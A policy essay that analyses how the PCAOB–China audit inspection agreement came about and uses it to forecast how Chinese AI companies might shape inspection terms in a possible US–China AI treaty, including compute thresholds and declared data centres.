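Investors rely on a company's auditor to catch errors and fraud in its accounts. In 2002 the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to check the auditors. Its inspectors read an auditor's working papers, which record what the auditor examined and why it accepted the company's figures. These papers can include details of the company's contracts, customers and dealings with government.

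The PCAOB inspects accounting firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, but for almost 20 years it could not do so properly in China. Beijing refused because the audit papers contained state secrets, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s securities regulator signals willingness to work with US over audit inspections*. In 2009 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) issued rules that limited American access on national security grounds. The two sides signed a memorandum in 2013 and began a pilot inspection in 2016. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) reports that the pilot ended in an impasse because the PCAOB judged its access insufficient.

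In August 2020 the CSRC said that it had given American regulators the working papers for many companies, according to CGTN's *China securities authority* (2020). It wanted such papers to pass between regulators, and it had been proposing a plan for joint inspections since 2019. The Americans wanted to choose the files themselves and see them in full, so the dispute was mostly about who controlled the inspection.

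Congress then set a deadline through the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020, which bans trading in a company's shares on American markets if a foreign government has prevented the PCAOB from inspecting the company's auditor for three years in a row. The law also requires such companies to disclose state ownership and any Communist Party officials on their boards. In December 2021 the PCAOB formally found that China was blocking its inspections. It said Chinese authorities insisted on a cooperative agreement before granting access, but persistently took positions that prevented the two sides from completing one or carrying it out.

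Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* (2022), a law firm's briefing, reports that over 160 companies were affected, with a combined value of about 1.5 trillion dollars. The first trading bans were due in 2024, and the Senate had passed a bill to bring them forward by a year. Under the law, companies faced bans over a policy they had not made. Alibaba's auditor, for example, could not show its audit papers to American inspectors without Beijing's permission, even if Alibaba wanted it to.

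### Beijing changes its secrecy rules

On 2 April 2022 the CSRC published a draft revision of its 2009 rules. The draft removed the requirement that on-site inspections of companies listed abroad be conducted mainly by Chinese regulators, or that foreign regulators rely on the Chinese regulators' findings. The CSRC issued it jointly with the finance ministry, the state secrets administration and the archives administration, according to Caixin Global's *China proposes revised rules to enable Sino-US audit cooperation* (2022). The secrets administration had the most obvious reason to object, so its participation suggests that someone senior had already settled the matter.

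Li (2022), in *Beijing Moves To Avoid Delisting of Chinese Companies in the U.S*, called the draft potentially a significant conciliatory step. GlobalCapital's *False positive* was more sceptical, because Beijing would still take part in inspections and the draft still limited foreigners' access to some companies that held data. Both were right, since the Chinese authorities gave up their claim to conduct the inspections but kept a role in supervising them.

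Businesses could comment until 17 April. ASIFMA (2022), an association of financial firms in Asia, sent the CSRC its recommendations two days before the deadline. These could have influenced the final wording but not the main concession, which was already in the draft. If companies caused that concession, they did so before April. In December 2021 the CSRC said that some Chinese companies were already "actively communicating" with Chinese and foreign regulators about listing in the United States, as CnEVPost's *Chinese securities regulator says it recently had constructive communication with US SEC* (2021) reported. The CSRC did not say what the companies asked for.

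The final rules came out in February 2023 and took effect on 31 March, according to Xinhua's *China revises regulation on secret protection, archive management in overseas listing* (2023). American inspectors had already finished their first full round of work by then. Beijing evidently didn't need the new rules in force to let them see the files, which suggests that a political decision mattered more than the legal obstacle.

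### Two accounts of one agreement

The PCAOB, the CSRC and the finance ministry signed an agreement on 26 August 2022 but did not publish it, reportedly at China's request. The Congressional Research Service noticed differences between the two sides' descriptions that could affect how the agreement worked. The CSRC gave a further account that December, which appears in Mondo Visione's *China Securities Regulatory Commission Officials Answered Reporter Question Regarding Progress* (2022). The table compares the two sides' descriptions.

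| Subject | American description | Chinese description |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of audits | PCAOB alone decides, without consulting China | Both sides plan inspections after thorough communication |
| Working papers | Complete and without redactions; some sensitive data for viewing only | Papers pass through the Chinese regulator; personal and certain other data get "proper treatment" |
| Interviews | Direct access to everyone who worked on the audit | Chinese officials take part and assist |
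| Taking information away | PCAOB may keep what it needs and share it with the US securities regulator | China's data security and privacy laws apply |

Showing inspectors a document without letting them copy it would satisfy both the American demand for complete papers and the Chinese demand for special treatment of personal data, so the descriptions conflict less than they seem to. Winston & Strawn's *Updates on Audit Oversight Cooperation* (2022) describes such an arrangement, in which inspectors could view certain "restricted data" only in private. This resembles managed access at a chemical plant, except that the audit inspectors see the sensitive material.

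China also insisted on reciprocity. Zou (2022), in *China and US Settle Audit Oversight Cooperation Agreement*, reports that the terms bind both sides equally and allow Chinese regulators to inspect accounting firms in the United States. Few American companies list in China, so this right had little immediate use, but it let Beijing present the agreement as cooperation between equals even though China had made a concession under threat.

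### What the inspectors saw in 2022

The PCAOB sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks that autumn to inspect two accounting firms, KPMG Huazhen from the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong. They began with five audits of listed companies and later added three more pieces of work, one because of something a firm disclosed on the first day. PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) reports that inspectors read thousands of pages and that Chinese authorities withheld and redacted nothing. The authorities also arranged every interview the inspectors wanted. On 15 December the board voted to withdraw its 2021 finding, which ended the immediate threat of delisting for about 200 companies, including Alibaba and JD.com, according to Bloomberg Law's *China ADR-Delisting Threat Eases as US Gets Access to Audits* (2022).

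The PCAOB's later reports make it hard to dismiss the inspections as a show, even though the board had an interest in announcing a success. The Accountant (2023) quotes the board as finding "unacceptable rates" of serious deficiencies at both firms, meaning cases where the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their conclusions. If the Chinese government had prepared the files to impress the inspectors, it would presumably have tried to avoid such a result.

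It is less certain that the inspectors opened the most sensitive files. The PCAOB says it chose from the types of audit that China used to keep from inspectors, including those of large state-owned companies. The Congressional Research Service wrote in September 2022 that the first batch included no state-owned company managed by the central government. Both statements can be true, since local governments also own large companies and the PCAOB added audits later. But eight pieces of work are a small sample, and the fact sheet doesn't name the companies.

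### The state-owned companies that left New York

On 12 August 2022, two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They were the oil companies PetroChina and Sinopec, a Sinopec subsidiary in Shanghai, the insurer China Life and the aluminium producer Chalco. They gave commercial reasons, including the cost of maintaining the listing and the low trading volume in their American shares. Private companies such as Alibaba stayed. Two state-owned airlines, China Eastern and China Southern, announced in January 2023 that they would leave too.

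Beijing may have withdrawn the companies whose secrets it most wanted to keep, then opened the files of the rest. This fits a Financial Times report from the previous month that China planned to sort American-listed companies into three groups, holding non-sensitive, sensitive and "secretive" data, according to Cyprus Mail's *China plans three-tier data strategy to avoid U.S. delistings* (2022). The CSRC denied the report, and Reuters quoted it as saying that it "has not studied" such a system. The FT relied on four unnamed people, so neither version is certain. The authorities could also have withdrawn a handful of companies without adopting any formal system.

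The timing of the airlines' departure adds a little to the suspicion. By January 2023 the PCAOB had withdrawn its finding, so the airlines no longer faced an immediate risk of a trading ban. They may have left because the listing was poor value, which is the reason companies in that position usually give, or because inspections would now happen every year.

However, the departures would have protected future audit files better than existing ones. Inspectors review finished audits, and the PCAOB could still have an interest in one from a year when the company traded in New York.

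State-owned companies could also afford to leave. Selling shares in New York was never their main source of funds, and Chinese state banks and domestic investors could supply much of the money they needed. Alibaba had many foreign shareholders and no government owner to support it. The pattern of who left and who stayed is therefore consistent with secrecy as the motive, but also with each company weighing the advantages and disadvantages of its listing.

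### Screening by the companies themselves

Sensitive information can also be kept out of an audit file without anyone withdrawing a company. A working paper contains only what the company gave its auditor. The CSRC's explanation of the August agreement gave companies the main responsibility for protecting information, and Davis Polk expected them to help decide whether material for their auditors contained state secrets. If a company withheld a secret from its auditor, the PCAOB could receive a complete, unredacted file that never included it.

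This would answer the American objection to the 2016 pilot while preserving the purpose of the secrecy rules. Companies were supposed to keep secrets out of their files, so the authorities no longer had to remove pages in front of the inspectors. The final rules extended this control. According to Mok (2023), the *Provisions on Strengthening the Work Associated with the Administration of Confidentiality* make all accounting files subject to government procedures when a Chinese company lists overseas.

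A company can hold back only so much from its auditor. An auditor who never sees a major contract cannot properly confirm the revenue from it, and a PCAOB inspector may notice the gap. In 2022 the inspectors found many cases of insufficient evidence, but the PCAOB said the number and type of problems resembled those in other first inspections around the world, so they are not a sign that Chinese companies were hiding anything in particular.

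This arrangement gave companies some control over how the agreement worked in practice, because they knew their own documents better than any official did. It was also a burden, because a company risked breaking Chinese secrecy law if it gave its auditor too much and risked a bad audit if it gave too little. Companies probably did not ask for this responsibility.

### Why Beijing gave way

Concern for the companies cannot explain the timing. They had wanted access to American investors for two decades, and Beijing had let the audit dispute continue throughout. In 2021 it had punished Didi for listing in New York against a regulator's advice. By April 2022 the companies' wishes had changed little, but the American deadline was getting closer. The Congressional Research Service also thinks the 2020 law probably prompted the agreement.

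The state had its own financial reasons to avoid mass delistings. In 2022 the American stock market was worth $52.2 trillion, 2.6 times as much as the mainland and Hong Kong markets combined, according to the same service. Chinese officials were steering companies to list at home, but still needed New York to raise capital and invest abroad. They were also trying to restore confidence after the crackdown on technology companies, which had begun to ease shortly before the draft secrecy rules came out. When the two sides reached the agreement, official sources told Chinese media that it would help keep American listings open and steady market expectations.

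It is difficult to separate this motive from concern for the companies, because a mass delisting would have hurt both interests. But the terms suggest that officials cared more about keeping the companies listed than about making compliance easy for them. If officials had mainly wanted to please companies, they would probably have reduced the legal risk of dealing with foreign auditors. Instead, they made companies responsible for protecting secrets and required government procedures for their files.

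Removing sensitive files from the process explains why Beijing could make the concession. The departure of some state-owned companies, the viewing-only arrangement and the companies' own screening all made it less dangerous to admit inspectors, but none of them gave Beijing a positive reason to do so. Without the threat of delisting, the authorities could have protected the most sensitive files more easily by continuing to refuse.

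The most likely explanation is that the American law meant refusal would threaten China's access to capital, and that screening then made agreement tolerable. Private companies mattered because the state wanted the money their listings brought in. They may also have pressed for a deal, and a warning from Alibaba about the cost of delisting would have mattered in early 2022. But the known negotiations were between regulators, and included three video meetings between the heads of the CSRC and the US securities regulator, according to Moomoo's *CSRC whether the companies added to the HFCAA provisional list*. No published document connects a particular term of the agreement to a company's request.

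### The arrangement in 2026

The inspections have continued for four years. In October 2026 the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China, the first visit there by a head of the board since the agreement. He watched inspectors at work in Shanghai and met the CSRC's chairman, Wu Qing, and a vice minister of finance in Beijing. In 2022 the inspectors did their fieldwork in Hong Kong, partly because China wanted to keep them there, so their presence in Shanghai is a sign of greater access.

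The PCAOB used the visit to repeat that it would not lower its standards in China and that continued full access was essential, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026). China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reports that Washington has been scrutinising the agreement more closely. The board can issue a new finding against China at any time if the authorities obstruct it, so the threat that produced the agreement still exists.

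Some American politicians now want to remove Chinese companies from US markets for reasons that audits cannot address. In July 2026 Representative John Moolenaar and Senator Rick Scott asked the US securities regulator to restrict companies that the Defense Department lists as Chinese military companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar* (2026). The department had added 65 names to the list in June. If the regulator agreed, a company on the list could lose access to American investors even after its auditor had given inspectors full access to its files, and Beijing would have less reason to keep allowing inspections.

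## Whether company preferences would count in the inspection terms of an AI treaty

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. Neither government has published an agreement that lets one country inspect the other's AI companies or data centres. Any forecast of how Chinese companies would affect such inspections is therefore an inference from earlier cases.

### What the two governments have agreed

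At their Beijing summit in May, the American and Chinese presidents agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI. Lawder reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026) that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected a protocol on keeping the most powerful models away from non-state groups. The two governments had not formally discussed AI risks since 2024, according to AI Safety China's *China-US launch AI dialogue* (2026).

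A first exchange took place in New York on 20 September, during a round of trade talks. Later that week, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments formally announced the dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical statements from both sides, except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Neither statement mentions inspection. The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, points out in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) that neither side agreed to slow anything down. Trump had written before the talks that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China felt the same.

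On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest the talks have come to verification, but a government can describe its tests without letting anyone visit a laboratory. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". Thibodeau's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) describes China's record of the meeting as short and adding little detail.

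Washington would need persuading as well as Beijing. The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) sums up the two leaders' public positions at the time.

### Who speaks for China

Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation in New York and met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry described the AI discussion as part of its economic and trade consultations with Washington. The foreign ministry had led the Chinese side in 2024.

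Other officials may matter more once the talks become technical. On 4 September Laurie Chen of Reuters reported that Beijing might choose Ding Xuexiang instead of He to lead. Ding sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top body, and coordinates policy on technology, AI and chips. The science minister, Yin Hejun, was another possible participant.

Companies may find economic officials easier to reach than diplomats. The commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai that summer about export limits, so it already knew some of their concerns. But a trade negotiator can give up something a company values in return for lower tariffs.

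None of these accounts names a Chinese company as a participant. The closest thing to a role for companies was Washington's suggestion of asking AI laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks. Chen also reports that Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI, sounded out Chinese counterparts on American proposals. The press has not identified a comparable go-between for Chinese companies. They may reach the negotiators through scholars, many of whom hear from company engineers, but there would be little public evidence of this.

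### Chinese views on a slowdown and on verification

No leading Chinese AI company is known to have published a position on foreign inspection. The debate about slowing AI development offers some clues to what companies and experts might accept.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to pace the development of new models. In it he also called for tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on Chinese distillation of American models. The Chinese foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering", and *Global Times* called it a "Cold War script".

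Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that the official attacks were mostly about how Amodei had described China and barely touched on pacing itself. Much of the Chinese technology and policy community was sceptical of the idea but did not reject it outright. Some distrusted Amodei's motives, while others doubted a slowdown could work. A few influential members of the policy community said in conversation that they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one response.

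Private conversations may be a better guide than the press to what experts would tell a minister, though outsiders cannot check them. Doubts about feasibility are also directly relevant to inspection, because a slowdown is hard to trust if nobody can verify it.

Chinese experts have been cooler in public. Several told Qi that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China (*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, 2026). *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, who directs a laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "Development is paramount". But in mid-November an article in the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. Thibodeau reports that Sheehan considered this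 the strongest language on the subject in an outlet that authoritative, though the article did not call for a slowdown.

Company leaders have talked more about building such systems than about restraining them. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, "a very plain idea". Neither comment was about a treaty, but a company with such plans would have good reason to resist limits on large training runs and to keep details of its own runs from outsiders.

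Chinese scholars writing about verification have mostly discussed who would set the terms. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote in May that China would not accept review or compliance frameworks defined by the United States alone. She supported reciprocal exchanges on safety incidents and model evaluation methods. She also warned against using AI security to justify treating open-source models and cloud services as security matters. Alibaba or Moonshot could have made the same argument, although nothing indicates that either prompted it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University proposed technical exchanges on evaluation and joint or parallel exercises. AI Safety China, which collected these views, records no proposal for site visits.

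Some American specialists are just as cautious. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said at a Brookings Institution event in October that arms control was not a suitable framework at this stage. He cited differences over the risks and a lack of the data needed for such negotiations, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

### A clause to test the system

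Suppose a treaty nevertheless allowed inspectors to visit declared data centres and check the records of large training runs, the long computations that turn data into models. These records can show how many chips a company used, for how long, and on what data. No government is known to have proposed this clause, so the forecasts for each part of it are inferences.

Xi and the Politburo Standing Committee would decide whether to accept inspection. Kyle Chan of Brookings said that even limited talks need a "green light from the top". Most companies would probably prefer no inspectors unless they got something in return, but their views would have little influence. In the audit dispute, Beijing gave way only under the threat of delistings.

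An AI treaty would need a comparable threat, or leaders who were frightened of AI themselves. There is little sign of either yet. In September China joined the United States in signing the Carolina Principles, which discourage new rules written specifically for AI.

Companies could still influence the leaders' estimate of what China would give up under a treaty. In October Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models about 3 per cent behind American ones on benchmarks, compared with 15 per cent earlier in the year. A country that has nearly caught up gives up less by agreeing to mutual limits, but it also has more secrets to protect. Leaders would probably ask Alibaba and DeepSeek how large the gap really was, and each company would have an interest in the answer.

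Negotiators would have to define a "large" training run, presumably with advice from the science and industry ministries. They might start from the draft export controls of October 2026, which use 10²⁶ operations of computation and 2 trillion parameters as separate tests. Which measure they choose could matter more than the number they set.

Engineers often estimate the computation in a training run with a simple formula:

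operations ≈ 6 × parameters in use × pieces of text

Many large models are sparse: they use only a small share of their parameters for each piece of text. A hypothetical model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time and trains on 30 trillion pieces of text would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations for training, less than a tenth of the export threshold. If it used all its parameters every time, training on the same text would take 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations, well above the threshold. A treaty threshold based on parameters would cover both versions, while one based on operations would cover only the second.

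Developers of sparse models would therefore want the treaty to count operations. They might also argue for excluding computation used to generate synthetic training text or run failed experiments. Companies would disagree about where to set the threshold, because a high one would exempt smaller developers and leave ByteDance and Alibaba facing most of the inspections.

Officials would need engineers to explain these choices, much as the CAC needed companies to explain recommendation algorithms. The 2023 generative AI measures and the 2026 companion AI measures also became narrower between draft and final text. Companies could therefore influence the unit of measurement, but their influence would be hard to prove because Beijing has its own reasons to prefer a definition that covers fewer Chinese models.

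The NDRC would probably draw up the list of sites with MIIT, and the armed forces would keep their own sites off it. The planners should already know where most of the large sites are. A contributor to DigiChina's forum on the current five-year plan explains that the plan reasserts central control over where computing capacity gets built.

Companies would want a short list of specific buildings that left out their offices and laboratories. Cloud companies would also worry that inspectors at a declared cloud site could come close to the data of thousands of customers, since the plan encourages organisations to move their computing to platforms such as Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud. Any company that had obtained American chips despite export controls would not want inspectors to count them.

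Under the chemical weapons treaty, too, the government declares the plants. The audit case suggests that Beijing might first move its most sensitive work out of inspectors' reach, as it may have done when state-owned companies delisted from New York. A private company could similarly affect what inspectors see, without any change to the treaty, by putting all its large training runs in one building and declaring only that building.

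The CAC and the state secrets administration would have the strongest claim to decide whether inspectors could see model weights or customer data. The commerce ministry would be involved too, because showing restricted technology to foreigners might count as exporting it.

A company with closed models, such as Baidu, would most obviously want to protect its weights, the finished values of a model's parameters. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of many of their models, so they would worry more about unreleased models, training methods and data. If Anthropic's accusations of distillation are right, the two companies' training records may contain answers taken from Claude, and an American inspector could find the proof. Washington already wanted to raise distillation in the September talks, according to Chen.

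These companies would therefore want inspectors to check how much computation a run used without reading the data. The CAC would probably agree, because it worries about user data reaching American companies. Beijing can accept this kind of compromise, as it did with managed access at chemical plants and the viewing-only arrangement for some audit data.

Companies would probably have the most influence over the treaty's text on how to prove the size of a training run without exposing its contents, because few officials could work that out alone. Beijing might also make the companies responsible for protecting state secrets, as it did under the audit agreement. A company that had succeeded in limiting inspectors' access could then still be punished for anything that leaked.

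The leadership and the foreign ministry would decide which country or organisation sent the inspectors. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, a spokesperson said in Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026), although it will also use the dialogue with Washington. Beijing would probably prefer inspectors from an international body to American officials, or else insist on an equal right to inspect American sites.

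A company would care more about where an inspector had worked. Moonshot would not want a former Anthropic engineer reading its records. But few people outside the leading laboratories understand the largest training runs, so an inspectorate might have to hire from those laboratories.

Beijing accepted American officials in the audit case, so companies are unlikely to determine the inspectors' nationality. Companies might obtain a waiting period before a competitor's recent employees could serve as inspectors, or a right to object to individual inspectors. Either would be a small concession for the state.

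China would then need domestic rules telling companies what to record, how to receive inspectors and what would happen if they refused. MIIT coordinates chemical inspections and would be a natural choice to run the AI inspections, but the CAC and the NDRC would probably want the job too. TC260 could specify the format of the records.

Companies would want long notice of inspections, one government contact, and to be asked only for records their software already produces. They would probably have the most influence on practical details like these, and they have done well on them before, as with TC260's chatbot tests and the consent clause in the companion AI measures.

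However, companies would have less room to influence the rules than in those cases, because the CAC could drop its own consent clause but no ministry could drop a record that the treaty required. The leaders might also treat the rules as a security matter and allow little consultation, as they did with the Cybersecurity Law.

### The case that security organs would decide everything

In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, the human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang (2026) argues that Chinese AI companies lack the independence of American ones. On this view, the state decides what AI is for, experts can advise only within limits it sets, and Beijing will bring a unified position to any negotiation. Wang notes that the authorities barred Manus executives from leaving China while investigating the company's sale to Meta. Executives who face that risk are unlikely to oppose the security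 services over an inspection clause.

Other evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports this view. Officials restricted the travel of AI staff and told companies to stop ordering an Nvidia chip, reportedly without publishing a draft of either instruction. If they handled inspections the same way, companies would have no comment period and no committee to join.

But much of Wang's evidence concerns public debate, such as deleted posts and founders who avoid large questions. It shows that companies can't campaign openly, but they have seldom relied on open campaigning. When the commerce ministry considered limiting foreign access to Chinese models, it called in three companies first, although this was plainly a security matter. The ministry may have ignored what they said, but it evidently wanted information that only they had. The security organs would need the same kind of information to judge which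 records would reveal secrets.

The security organs would probably decide which sites to declare, who could enter them and what to keep hidden. They have less reason to care about the format of a log or the unit used to define a large training run. But the companies would lose any dispute over these details that involved a state secret.

### Company secrets as a pretext

Beijing might also refuse inspection for its own reasons and say it was protecting companies' trade secrets, which is a respectable excuse because American companies have them too. Company preferences would then seem influential but have no effect, since the state would have refused anyway.

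The audit dispute gives some grounds for suspicion. Beijing's secrecy objections may have been sincere, but they did not make inspection impossible once Beijing wanted an agreement.

Beijing's response to a technical solution would help show whether it was concerned about company secrets. Suppose inspectors offered to work on the company's own machines, copy nothing and see only the amount of computation. If Beijing had been worried about secrets, it should then object only to whatever the offer failed to protect. If it raised a new objection each time one was resolved, the secrets were probably a pretext. It would also help to know whether companies had raised the problem before the government did, but their submissions would probably stay private.

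Even if the government defended trade secrets only as a pretext, companies could benefit, because after months of making that argument it would find it awkward to sign a treaty that left those secrets exposed.

### Companies that might want inspectors

Some Chinese companies might welcome inspection if it brought them better chips or more foreign customers, contrary to the usual assumption that companies push Beijing to refuse it. ByteDance and Alibaba, which had been ordering Nvidia's chips, might accept a few data centre visits in exchange for a reliable supply. A company that sells AI services abroad might also reassure its customers by passing an inspection.

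Beijing has shown interest in such a trade. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the United States brought technical experts to the 2024 talks to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under President Biden, thinks China still sees Washington's wish for talks as a chance to extract concessions, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*.

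Chinese companies would not all want the same bargain, though. Huawei and Cambricon, which the government wants to support, benefit when Chinese developers can't buy Nvidia's chips. ByteDance might therefore want those chips more than the officials negotiating on its behalf do.

Washington may never make the offer. The Carnegie Endowment commentary urges it to reject any exchange of chips for safety commitments, and Amodei wants export controls tightened. The two governments left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved in Shenzhen (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Access to foreign markets could be easier to offer, and the audit agreement shows that it can work. But in the audit dispute, the United States could threaten to delist Chinese companies from its own exchanges. It has less control over whether customers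 in other countries use Chinese models, especially those that anyone can download.
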